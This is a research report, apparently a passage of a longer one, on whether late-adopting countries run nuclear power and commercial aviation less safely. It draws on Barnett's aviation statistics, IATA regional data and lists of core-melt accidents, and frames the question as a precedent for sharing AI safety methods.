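# Do countries that adopt a technology late run it less safely? Evidence from nuclear power and aviation, and what it means for AI safety assistance

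## What the question asks, and why the answer could go either way

Civil nuclear power and commercial aviation each began in a few countries and spread to others over several decades. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had reactors feeding their grids in the 1950s. *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Bangladesh joined them on 17 November 2026, when the first unit of its Rooppur plant supplied power for a trial run of eight to ten hours. This report calls the states that first developed and operated a technology pioneers, and states that began operating it well after them, such as Bangladesh, latecomers.

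People in nuclear power and aviation have long worried that latecomers have more accidents. The question has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence too. Some AI developers, and the states that host them, are followers whose best models trail the most capable ones. Leading governments and companies have to decide whether to share safety methods with them. If late adopters of older hazardous technologies ran them less safely, and if certain kinds of outside help narrowed the gap, that decision has a precedent.

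### Late, poor, inexperienced, behind

Lateness refers only to when a country adopts a technology, but people commonly suppose that a latecomer is also poor, inexperienced and behind the technical frontier, meaning the best designs and methods in use anywhere. They are often right. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, plotted national income per head against telegrams sent in 1900, telephone lines in 1950 and internet use in 2000, and each time the poorer countries tended to use the technology less. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who founded the study of latecomers, wrote of "backwardness" without defining it clearly. According to the lecture notes *Topic 12 Economics Backwardness*, economists often measure it by income per head, which treats being late and being poor as the same variable.

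A country's wealth does not by itself determine when it adopts nuclear power. The United Arab Emirates was rich and adopted it late. Kuwait, also rich, has planned a nuclear programme on and off since the early 1970s, but dropped it after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, according to *Expansion of Nuclear Power Technology to New Countries* (Budnitz, Rogner and Shihab-Eldin). Pakistan was poor but had a reactor running by the early 1970s. *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) mentions it as a small economy that managed this while also pursuing nuclear weapons. The same study found that the size of the economy, growth in electricity demand, dependence on imported energy and closeness to a major supplier largely explained which of 79 countries connected a first sizeable reactor between 1950 and 2018, and when. Late entrants therefore differ from the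 pioneers, and from countries that never enter, in ways that may themselves affect safety.

A country that adopts a technology late can also become experienced with it. Experience in nuclear power is usually measured in reactor-years, each of which is one reactor operating for one year, so a country with many reactors gains experience quickly. China connected its first power reactor only in the 1990s, but it is now neither inexperienced nor obviously behind. IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026) counts 64 operable reactors there, and China accounted for nine of the eleven construction starts worldwide in 2025.

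A latecomer's first reactor may well be of a newer design than most of the reactors operating in the countries it learns from. Of the 417 reactors in the age table that the IAEA (2026) published in July, 207 were at least forty years old, and all 207 are in countries that already had nuclear power in the mid-1980s.

### Who keeps reactors and aircraft safe

In nuclear power, a vendor designs and supplies the reactor, often with training and spare parts. The operator runs it and has primary responsibility for safety, because only the operator controls the plant directly. A national regulator licenses the plant, inspects it and can order it to shut down. International bodies mostly advise and have little power over states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, writes safety standards and sends review teams, but only to states that invite them. Under the Convention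 on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their plants every three years and comment on one another's reports. Budnitz and his co-authors call the convention "quasi voluntary" because states face no sanction for falling short. Operators have their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which runs confidential reviews of plants. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the severity of events. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* classes levels 1 to 3 as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. The events people fear most are core-melt accidents, in which the fuel partly or wholly melts.

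Aviation has a similar chain of responsibility, with stronger international oversight. A manufacturer designs the aircraft, and the aviation authority of its home country certifies the type. An airline flies it under a licence from its own national authority, which also licenses pilots and checks maintenance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another United Nations agency, sets minimum standards and audits the national authorities. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, audits airlines. Aircraft cross borders and reactors do not, so a government that distrusts another country's oversight can refuse to let that country's airlines land. To measure safety, researchers either divide passengers killed by passengers carried (the death risk per boarding) or estimate the chance of being killed on a flight picked at random, weighting each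 crash by the share of passengers who died (the death risk per flight).

### Three kinds of help

A country that adopts a technology late usually gets help, most tangibly from the vendor. At Rooppur, the agreement with the Russian contractor provides for a ten-month trial run of the first unit before it sells electricity at full capacity, according to Xinhua's *Bangladeshi first nuclear power unit joins national grid* (2026). The 1,200-megawatt unit supplied 350 megawatts on its first day. Under such a contract, the buyer gets a reactor, manuals, and temporary help from people who have started up similar reactors. But the vendor also has a product to sell and a schedule to meet, and its staff eventually leave.

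Safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats risk in daily work, is harder to deliver. An operator can buy a procedure for reporting a faulty valve, but not the expectation that a junior technician who reports one will be thanked. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and nobody can fully write down, so it spreads through secondments, joint crews and years spent in another operator's control room.

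Peer review falls between the two. Experienced staff from other operators or regulators inspect a plant, an airline or a national authority and report their findings to it. Who gets reviewed depends on the kind of association. IATA works as a certification club, which requires members to pass its audit and denies the benefits of membership to everyone else. WANO is closer to a reputation collective, which tries to include every operator and help the weakest, because one operator's accident harms them all.

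### Why a late start might be dangerous

Budnitz and his co-authors make the fullest case for worry. In April 2018 they counted four countries building their first nuclear plant. They agree that a reactor must be well designed and well built, but they write that where a capable and independent regulator exists, a weak safety culture is typically the main reason for poor safety performance. They add that safety culture can make or break a newcomer's programme. The symptoms of a weak one include poor operator training, staff who do not question errors, workers who fear ridicule or retaliation if they raise a concern, managers who ignore what their staff report, a regulator that is under political control or short of money, and widespread bribery.

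There are clear reasons why a new programme would be exposed to these. Nobody in the country has lived through a reactor emergency. The regulator has never overseen a reactor, and its staff may learn how to do so from the vendor they are supposed to regulate. The government it answers to has staked money and prestige on the opening date. Under the IAEA's "milestones" guidance, a country should meet hundreds of infrastructure targets before it commissions a plant, including an electrical grid with at least ten times the capacity of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. *Strengthening Global Nuclear Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, raises concerns about the combination of complex, relatively untested reactor types with developing countries that have neither operated nor regulated a reactor.

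Rapid expansion makes it worse, because a country that doubles its fleet in a few years has to staff the new plants with people who have just finished training or take the best crews from the old ones. A government that hides its incidents deprives its own operators of the lessons and gives outsiders no reason to offer help before something serious happens. The IAEA publishes a review team's findings only if the state agrees.

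However, this argument is largely about weak states and only partly about late adopters. Corruption, a regulator captured by the industry, and workers' fear of their bosses would endanger a reactor even in a country with fifty years of nuclear experience. Experience can also make people complacent. When the 2011 tsunami struck the Fukushima plant, its operator was sophisticated and its regulator had decades of experience, but both had come to believe the plant was safe enough.

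### Why it might be an advantage

The opposite case starts from economics. Marx wrote that the industrially developed country shows the less developed one "a picture of the latter's future". Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, thought this half true. He argued that a backward country's development may differ fundamentally from the pioneer's because the country is backward. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, describes the mechanism. Latecomers in nineteenth-century Europe found substitutes for what economists considered prerequisites of industry, such as capital and skilled labour. Germany used large banks, and Russia, which was further behind, used the state. Latecomers also borrowed advanced techniques without having to invent them, and they grew in a spurt once industrialization began.

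A country that adopts a technology late can use designs that others have debugged and rules that others have written, and it can learn from accidents that others have suffered. An airline founded in 1990 did not have to lose aircraft to learn about metal fatigue in pressurised cabins. A country that bought its first reactor in 2010 could read what had gone wrong at Chernobyl. Newer designs may also be safer. Budnitz and his colleagues put the chance of core damage in a well-designed and well-run plant of the present kind at a few in 100,000 per year. Some developers of newer reactors claim a tenth of that or less, but only calculations support those claims. The newest design also has the fewest years of operation elsewhere, so a latecomer that buys it gives up part of the advantage of being late.

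Gerschenkron was writing about growth, and the features he counted as strengths are close to what the pessimists fear when the technology is a reactor: rapid spurts of growth, very large plants, a directing state and dependence on foreign technology. Fishlow remarks that an advantage in one historical setting can readily become a disadvantage in another, and he faults the theory for its limited treatment of countries that tried to catch up and failed.

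Acemoglu and his co-authors turned the idea into a formal model. In it, a country behind the frontier can improve quickly by adopting what already exists, and the further behind it is, the more there is to adopt. In the long run, every country therefore improves at the frontier's pace, but it may never catch up. How far behind it settles depends on its absorptive capacity, its ability to take in and use outside knowledge, which poor schooling, poor management and bad institutions reduce. If safety behaves like productivity, we should expect latecomers to improve fast but stay somewhat behind.

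### A learning curve with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how both camps can be right. Suppose that accidents become rarer as experience accumulates, and that some of the experience can be other people's:

accident rate = a × (own experience + s × others' experience)^(−b)

Here a is the accident rate after one unit of experience, b sets how strongly further experience lowers that rate, and s is the share of others' experience that transfers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). As an invented example, let a = 1 and b = 0.5, so that four times the experience halves the rate. Suppose the latecomer has 1 unit of experience and the pioneer has 100. If a quarter of the pioneer's experience transfers, the latecomer has the equivalent of 1 + 0.25 × 100 = 26 units, and its accident rate is 1/√26, or about 0.20.

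| Share that transfers (s) | Latecomer now | Pioneer when it had 1 unit | Pioneer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

With a quarter transferred, the latecomer is five times as safe as the pioneer was at the same stage, and about half as safe as the pioneer is today. That row could support an optimistic or a pessimistic answer, depending on the comparison. The optimistic answer rests on a same-stage comparison, between the latecomer now and the pioneer when it had equal experience, which is the one needed to judge whether a country is repeating the pioneer's mistakes. A passenger choosing an airline needs the less favorable same-year comparison, between the two in one calendar year. For AI, the same-stage comparison is between a follower's model and the leader's earlier model of equal capability.

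The table also shows that early help reduces the rate most. Raising transfer from zero to a quarter cuts the rate by four fifths, to 0.20. Raising it from a quarter to nine tenths takes far more effort and lowers the rate only to 0.105. If real accidents follow a curve roughly like this one, the first crude lessons prevent more of them than all the later refinement.

Weak institutions raise a. If a poor regulator triples a for the latecomer while a quarter of the pioneer's experience still transfers, the latecomer's rate is 0.59, nearly six times the pioneer's current rate but still well below the pioneer's starting rate. With the same transfer, the latecomer would do worse than the pioneer did at the start only if its a were more than five times the pioneer's. The view that latecomers repeat the whole early record therefore requires either that their institutions are far worse or that almost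 no experience transfers.

The latecomer catches up slowly even when both countries keep learning. If each country gains ten more units of experience and s stays at 0.25, the latecomer's rate falls to 0.16 and the pioneer's to 0.095, which shrinks the ratio between them from just under 2 to about 1.7. But s is unlikely to stay constant. A case study of reactor building in China, summarised in a research column from IDE, Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, found that the weight of imported learning relative to learning by doing fell and then rose as the country caught up.

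### Why statistics cannot fully isolate lateness

We can't measure the effect of adopting late directly by comparing countries' accident rates with everything else held equal, because the year a country entered plus the years it has operated equals the calendar year. A country that started in 1985 had operated for 25 years by 2010, and a country that started later could not have had as many years of operation by then.

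Call entry year E, years of operation X and calendar year C, and suppose that each shifts the logarithm of the accident rate by its own amount per year:

log rate = αE + βX + γC

Since C = E + X, this is the same as (α + γ)E + (β + γ)X. We can estimate the two sums in parentheses from the data, but not α, β and γ separately. Both comparisons have this problem. In a same-year comparison, a country that entered one year later also has one year less experience, so the difference between the countries is α − β, which combines lateness with inexperience. In a same-stage comparison, the later entrant reaches the same experience one calendar year later, when designs and rules everywhere have advanced, so the difference is α + γ, which combines lateness with worldwide progress.

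Counting experience in reactor-years or flights makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of adopting late, because countries accumulate those at different speeds. But countries that build quickly also differ from those that build slowly in wealth, politics and much else.

Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, faced the same identity with reactors in place of countries, and their study shows how much the answer can depend on how it is handled. They used reports of safety events at all 58 French reactors from 1997 to 2015. To separate a reactor's age from its generation, they assumed that reactors on the same site belong to one generation, because they share a design, managers, staff and cooling water. Small differences in start-up date within a site then reveal the effect of age. In the raw data, older reactors had more automatic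 shutdowns. After controlling for site and calendar year, they found that shutdowns instead fell by an average of 42% with each decade of operation, though the effect varied a good deal between sites. When they counted all reported events instead of only shutdowns, age again appeared to make safety worse. A shutdown is impossible to hide because the reactor stops delivering power, but most other events are recorded only if a manager notices and chooses to report them. This problem must be larger between countries, which have different regulators and different degrees of secrecy.

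Accidents are also rare, which makes comparison harder. Two reactors running for thirty years give 60 reactor-years. At 3 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is about 1 in 550. If the operator were ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be only about 1 in 56. Thirty years without an accident in a small programme is therefore little help in distinguishing a good operator from a bad one, so researchers also study minor events, inspection results and case histories. Comparing two countries that bought the same reactor or aircraft from the same vendor is the closest international equivalent to comparing two reactors on one French site, but the countries still differ in their wealth, their regulators and the people at the controls.

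## Air passenger deaths by country

Airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year, so national safety records are far more informative in aviation than in nuclear power. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has compared these records for decades. His studies leave little doubt that flying is more dangerous in some countries than in others, but it is harder to tell from them whether adopting aviation late is related to the difference.

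### Two ways to count deaths

Barnett uses both the death risk per boarding, which depends on how many passengers die, and the death risk per flight, which depends on what share of those on board die. In *Airline Safety*, Barnett illustrates the difference with two crashes that each kill 28 people, one on an aircraft carrying 28 passengers and the other on an aircraft carrying 280. The two crashes count the same per boarding, but per flight the second counts as only a tenth of the first, since nine in ten of its passengers survived. The per-flight measure also does not depend on how many seats the airline sold. If a Boeing 737 hits a mountain and everyone dies, the crash is equally strong evidence of poor safety whether the aircraft was full or a third full.

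For these reasons Barnett long preferred the risk per flight. But this measure counts every flight equally, even though large aircraft carry more passengers. In 2008–17, flights with fatalities carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights, so the risk per flight overstated the danger to the average passenger. Barnett therefore came to prefer the risk per boarding.

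Both measures ignore accidents in which nobody dies. Such accidents are far more numerous, but *World Aviation Safety Data* (Barnett, 1997) found them a poor guide to the risk of death. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per 100,000 US domestic flights doubled, while the death risk per flight fell by two-thirds. Among major US airlines in 1990–96, those with more frequent serious accidents had, if anything, a lower death risk (a correlation of −0.34). Fatal crashes were so few that the negative sign may be due to chance, but nobody could have identified the deadlier airlines from their minor accidents. Bizet and his colleagues had similar trouble with the minor events that French reactors reported.

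### Three groups of countries

Barnett (2010), in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, divided the world into three groups. The safest was the traditional First World: the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Israel. A middle group of "advancing" nations combined places that had recently become rich, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with newly industrialized countries such as Brazil, China and India. The third group contained every other country. The table follows the groups through his later studies.

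| Period and measure | Safest group | Middle group | Highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–07, per flight | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 2008–12, per flight | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 600,000 |
| 2008–17, per boarding | 1 in 28.8 million | 1 in 10.9 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 2008–17, per boarding, after regrouping | 1 in 33.2 million | 1 in 7.4 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
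| 2018–22, per boarding | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 2.2 million |

The last row comes from a study by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* puts the third group's risk at 36.5 times the first group's, which works out to about 1 in 2.2 million. That is still a small risk. Barnett described the contrast in his 2010 study as one "between safe and very safe, and not between safe and dangerous", according to INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010).

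Barnett also tested whether each group was homogeneous, meaning that its members differed from one another no more than chance would explain. For 2000–07, the differences within the groups were not statistically significant, while those between the groups were highly significant. For 2008–17, only the First World group passed this test. In the middle group, China had a death risk of 1 in 79.6 million boardings, against 1 in 7.4 million for the rest. In the third group, the Eastern European countries had no passenger deaths in ten years, while the others had a risk of 1 in 1.2 million.

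Barnett responded by moving China and Eastern Europe into the safest group, which is why the table has two rows for 2008–17. The new groups better describe where flying is safe. But because they are partly based on safety records, a large gap between them is no longer independent evidence about what makes a country safe. The original groups, which Barnett based on wealth and development, are better for that purpose.

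The middle group's progress was less steady than the table suggests. Barnett (2013), in *Moving Up*, reported that its death risk per boarding in 2008–12 was 1 in 16 million, close to the First World's 1 in 18 million. In 2010 he had wondered whether national culture was holding these countries back, but in 2013 he warned against such explanations for a gap that might no longer exist. Over the whole decade to 2017, however, the group's risk was more than two and a half times the First World's.

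Single countries are even harder to judge. Malaysia's airlines had no passenger deaths in 2000–07, then lost two airliners in 2014. Barnett (2015) found in *World Airline Safety* that Malaysia's record over 2000–14 did not differ significantly from that of the middle group as a whole (p = 0.22). He saw no more reason to single the country out as bad after 2014 than to single it out as exceptionally good before then.

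The third group's risk per flight was 1 in 800,000 in both 2000–07 and 2008–17, but *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* (MIT News) reports that its risk per boarding fell from 1 in 400,000 in 1998–2007 to 1 in 1.2 million in 2008–17. By either measure, as Barnett noted in *Aviation Safety* (2020), these countries did not narrow the gap with the rest of the world, although they had much more room to improve. Some of the worst operators may also go unmeasured. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) points out that many airlines with fatal accidents have no data on how many flights they make, so nobody can calculate a reliable rate for them.

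### Early and late starters

A country's group does not depend on when it began flying passengers. Colombia's Avianca traces its history to an airline founded in 1919, the same year as the Dutch KLM, yet Colombia is in the third group. The Soviet Union had an airline from 1923 and went on to build one of the largest in the world. The organisations that held this experience fell apart after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia then became one of the most dangerous places in the world to board a commercial aircraft, according to Dempsey in *Breaking Up Aeroflot*. Soviet safety had been improving, and Dempsey blames the reversal on the way the industry was privatised.

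Some late starters also have good records. Israel, whose airline El Al dates from 1948, has been in Barnett's safest group throughout. Emirates started in 1985 and Qatar Airways in the 1990s. Their home countries, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, were in the middle group in 2018–22, when that group's risk was as low as the First World's. Czechoslovakia and Poland had national airlines in the 1920s, so the starting date cannot explain why Eastern Europe's record improved sharply after 2007.

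These cases show that an early start is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, but it may still matter on average. The risk in an individual country can also differ from that of its group. The date of entry is ambiguous too. China had an airline by 1930, but the great majority of its passenger flights have taken place since 1990. A proper test would compare countries that have similar incomes and institutions but began mass air travel at different times.

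The strongest hint of a lateness effect in Barnett's data is the middle group's record around the turn of the century. Barnett had found that this group was about as safe as the poorest countries in 1987–96. In 2000–07 its risk was still seven times the First World's, and the third group's risk was only two and a half times the middle group's, although some middle-group countries had already reached First World incomes or life expectancy. Within the group, the newly rich countries did no better than the newly industrialized ones, so safety evidently did not improve as soon as incomes rose. That fits the idea that oversight and good habits take longer to build than an economy, but the evidence is about countries that became rich late, and some of them had been flying for a long time.

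There is also some evidence from within the United States after airline deregulation. Oster and colleagues cite work by the economist Ian Savage, which found that new entrants in the early 1990s had worse safety records than established carriers. Other studies gave mixed results. Both kinds of airline answered to the same regulator and used the same airports, so inexperience is a more plausible explanation here than it is for differences between countries.

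These are all same-year comparisons, but Barnett's long series on the First World also allows a same-stage comparison. The First World's death risk per flight was 1 in 400,000 in the 1960s, 1 in 1 million in the 1970s, 1 in 4 million in the 1980s and 1 in 6 million in the 1990s. For 2008–14, Barnett put the risk at 1 in 700,000 for the third group and 1 in 5 million for the middle group. The poorest countries were therefore about as safe as the First World had been around 1970, and the middle group about as safe as it had been in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

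Although the risks were equal, the two groups may have had different amounts of experience. Regular airline service began in Europe in 1919, so the pioneers had been flying for about fifty years by around 1970. Ethiopian Airlines first flew in 1946, and many other African national airlines date from around 1960, so by 2008–14 they had also been flying for about fifty years. If experience is measured in years, the third group was doing no better than the pioneers had at the same stage, despite having far better aircraft and fifty years of other countries' accidents to learn from. But the third group's well over a hundred countries together made only about 4 million flights a year, so most of them had much less practice than the United States had by 1970. How the groups compare at the same stage therefore depends on whether years or flights are the better measure of experience, which the accident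 data cannot settle.

### Airlines that fly the same routes

An airline's risk also depends on where it flies. Barnett's earlier talk, *World Airline Safety*, compared the jet flights of First World and developing-world airlines in 2000–05. Overall, the death risk per flight was 1 in 13 million on First World airlines and 1 in 1.5 million on developing-world airlines. But on routes between a First World city and a developing-world city, which both groups served, the risk was 1 in 1.5 million for both. Barnett later extended this comparison to 2000–14 and found a risk of 1 in 2 million on First World airlines and 1 in 2.5 million on developing-world airlines.

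One explanation is that the places themselves are more dangerous, with short runways, poor air traffic control, high ground near airports and missing landing aids. Accidents do cluster around airports. The final approach and landing take up about 4% of flight time but account for 36% of fatal accidents, according to Boeing figures reproduced by Oster and colleagues. Another explanation is selection. A developing country usually sends its best airline and newest jets to Paris or New York, where the authorities can turn away an airline they distrust.

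In 2000–05, developing-world airlines had the same risk on the shared routes as on their flights in general, 1 in 1.5 million. If selection were the main reason, they should have been clearly safer on the shared routes. First World airlines' risk was about nine times as high on these routes as overall, which suggests that the places affect the risk. But the places cannot be the whole explanation. If they were, a flight from London to Lagos, which uses one First World airport, should be safer than a flight between two developing-world cities, but the risk on flights within the developing world was slightly lower, at 1 in 2 million.

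The numbers are probably too small to support such fine reasoning. Barnett's yearly totals imply that accidents on the shared routes in those six years amounted to only four or five full crashes for both groups of airlines together, so a twofold or even threefold difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed. The longer period makes a large difference less likely, but it does not show which of the two explanations is right. Both could be true, if the airlines from developing countries that fly the shared routes are strong ones and the airports on those routes are difficult.

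Barnett advises passengers that when two jet airlines compete on a route, safety is very rarely a reason to prefer one, and this holds under either explanation. The finding also means that part of what looks like bad flying in latecomer countries is due to their ground infrastructure, and that some of their airlines may already be as safe as those of the pioneers, even where the national average is poor.

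### Which country a crash counts against

Barnett assigns each crash to the airline's home country. For 2000–07, he also tried assigning crashes to the country where they happened, and he reports nearly identical results. Neither method assigns a crash to the country that designed the aircraft.

This matters a great deal for 2018–22 because two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in that period killed 346 people. Indonesia's Lion Air lost a plane in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines lost one in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives found serious faults in Boeing's design and in the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of it. Indonesian investigators also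 listed design and certification among the causes of the first crash, along with a sensor that an American repair shop had miscalibrated and Lion Air's poor handling of the same fault on the previous flight.

Indonesia and Ethiopia are both in the third group. The published figures for 2018–22 imply roughly 880 passenger deaths in that group, including 330 on the two MAX flights. Leaving out both crashes would lower the ratio between the third group and the first two from 36.5 to about 23. Counting them in the safer groups instead, because the aircraft was American, would lower it to about 7. But that would be unfair to the safer groups, since American and European airlines flew the same type without a fatal crash and the Lion Air maintenance failures were real. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how the two crashes are counted, though the third group is clearly worse in every version.

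Smaller aviation authorities generally rely on the certificate that the manufacturer's home country issues, so they adopt any mistake the pioneer's regulator makes. The case therefore also complicates the usual picture of a latecomer mishandling a sound foreign product. After the second crash, China and Indonesia grounded the model two days before the United States did.

The worst crash in the two safer groups in those years was in China, where a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in March 2022. It accounts for 123 of the 153 passenger deaths in the two groups, according to MIT News. Barnett and Reig Torra kept China in the first group and counted the crash in full. The Wall Street Journal reported two months after the crash that American officials believed someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into the dive. Even if they are right, the crash belongs in the total, because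 the study covers deliberate acts as well as accidents. Without it, the risk in the two groups would have been about 1 in 400 million boardings instead of 1 in 80 million.

### The record since 2022

The middle group matched the First World in 2018–22, but this did not last. In August 2024 a turboprop of the Brazilian airline Voepass crashed, killing all 62 people on board. That December a Jeju Air jet crashed in South Korea, killing 179. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. All three airlines are from middle-group countries. The safest group also had a serious crash in January 2025, when a PSA Airlines jet collided with an army helicopter over Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet. According to IATA (2026), the Air India and PSA crashes accounted for more than 77% of deaths on board in 2025.

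Worldwide, accidents in 2025 were about as frequent as in other recent years, but they killed far more people. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. Eight were fatal, with 394 deaths on board, about twice the five-year average of 198. ICAO, which defines accidents differently and covers only scheduled flights, counted 85 accidents, four of them fatal, and 387 deaths. ICAO's rate of 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about 1 in 13 million, is close to Barnett's world figure of 1 in 13.7 million for 2018–22.

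IATA also publishes rates by the region where airlines are registered. Its "fatality risk" is similar to Barnett's death risk per flight. The five-year averages below come from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). North Asia is mainly China, and the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) consists of Russia and other former Soviet republics.

| Region, 2021–25 | All accidents per million flights | Fatality risk per million flights | Jets only | Turboprops only |
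|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9.37 | 1.83 | 0.00 | 4.12 |
| CIS | 2.26 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 8.04 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| North America | 1.33 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Europe | 1.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| North Asia | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| World | 1.27 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

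North America, where much of commercial aviation began, did worse than the Middle East, Asia-Pacific and North Asia when all accidents are counted. Barnett's warning about non-fatal accidents applies here, since tail strikes and ground damage make up much of the total. Africa has by far the highest fatality risk of any region, followed by the former Soviet republics.

In both regions, every death on board in those five years was on a turboprop. African jets had more than five times the world's jet accident rate, but nobody on board died. Worldwide, the fatality risk was far higher on turboprops than on jets, and IATA's figures for 2025 imply that turboprops accounted for more than a third of African airlines' flights, compared with about a tenth of flights worldwide. Africa's greater use of turboprops may therefore explain part of its gap. But it cannot explain all of it, because the fatality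 risk on African turboprops was about five times the world average for turboprops, while those flown by European and North American airlines had no deaths on board in the same five years.

African countries also learn less from their accidents. Under international rules, the country where an accident happens must investigate it and publish a final report. IATA found that 19% of accidents in Africa in 2019–23 had a completed report, compared with 78% in North America and 81% in the CIS.

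## Nuclear accidents and reactor performance by country

Barnett could compare countries over tens of millions of flights a year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for only 14,766 reactor-years, and so few of their cores had melted that adding or removing one accident changes the comparison between countries.

### Where reactor cores have melted

The IAEA publishes no list of past core-melt accidents, so researchers compile their own lists, which differ. The table combines accidents named in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018), *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) and *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018). It covers power reactors and the experimental reactors and prototypes that led to them, but not weapons reactors such as Windscale, which caught fire in 1957.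 In each accident, fuel melted or suffered serious damage. The fourth column counts from the country's first reactor of any kind.

| Reactor | Country | Year | Years since first reactor | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-I | United States | 1955 | 13 | Experimental |
| Sodium Reactor Experiment | United States | 1959 | 17 | Experimental |
| SL-1 | United States | 1961 | 19 | Army prototype |
| Fermi 1 | United States | 1966 | 24 | Prototype |
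| Chapelcross 2 | Britain | 1967 | 20 | Power and plutonium |
| Lucens | Switzerland | 1969 | 12 | Prototype |
| Saint-Laurent A1 | France | 1969 | 21 | Power |
| Leningrad 1 | Soviet Union | 1975 | 29 | Power |
| Beloyarsk 2 | Soviet Union | 1977 | 31 | Power |
| Bohunice A1 | Czechoslovakia | 1977 | 20 | Prototype |
| Three Mile Island 2 | United States | 1979 | 37 | Power |
| Saint-Laurent A2 | France | 1980 | 32 | Power |
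| Chernobyl 1 | Soviet Union | 1982 | 36 | Power |
| Chernobyl 4 | Soviet Union | 1986 | 40 | Power |
| Greifswald 5 | East Germany | 1989 | 32 | Power |
| Fukushima Daiichi 1–3 | Japan | 2011 | 54 | Power |

Twelve of the sixteen accidents happened in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or France. We count those four countries and Canada as the pioneers because they were the only ones with reactors in the 1940s. The pioneers also did most of the early experimental work, which led to four of the twelve accidents. If we exclude prototypes, the count depends on how much fuel must melt for an event to qualify as an accident, and on whether three reactors wrecked by one tsunami count as one accident or three.

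| Who counts, and how | Accidents | In pioneer states | If Japan is a pioneer too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, by reactor | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Rose and Sweeting, Fukushima as one | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, by reactor | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, Fukushima as one | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Raju includes the two accidents at Saint-Laurent, the first of which melted 50 kg of fuel, and the one at Greifswald. Wheatley and colleagues exclude accidents that melted less than 1% of the core, and say the fuel at Greifswald overheated without melting. Rose and Sweeting count Chapelcross as their fourth accident. None of them counts the Soviet accidents of 1975 to 1982, although Wheatley and colleagues rate the ones at Beloyarsk 2 and Chernobyl 1 at INES level 5, the same as Three Mile Island.

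Pioneers have had most of the accidents, but the five of them (counting Russia and Ukraine as the Soviet Union) also had 61% of the world's reactor-years by the end of 2011, based on Rose and Sweeting's appendix. If every country had the same accident rate per reactor-year, we would expect about three in five accidents to happen in pioneer countries. The observed shares, from two in five to three in four, are compatible with that.

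None of the three worst nuclear power accidents happened in a country new to the technology. The United States had been producing nuclear electricity for 22 years at the time of Three Mile Island, the Soviet Union for 32 at the time of Chernobyl, and Japan for 48 at the time of Fukushima. Japan is the hardest country to classify as an early or late adopter, because it bought its first commercial reactors from Britain and the United States, which makes it a latecomer relative to them, but had decades of experience by the time of its accident.

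Some smaller accidents did happen in a country's first power reactor. Lucens in Switzerland and Bohunice A1 in Czechoslovakia each failed within about four years of joining the grid. Both were largely domestic designs that no other country had run, so the two countries were more like pioneers than buyers of a proven product. New reactors also had accidents in experienced countries. Three Mile Island 2 had been in commercial operation for three months when its accident happened, and Greifswald 5 had only just started up.

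### How often it happens

Rose and Sweeting counted four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years. In an earlier article on the same work, *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), they put the rate at one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. With only four accidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. The official US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had predicted one in 20,000. If that rate had held worldwide, the chance of four or more core melts by 2011 would have been under 1%.

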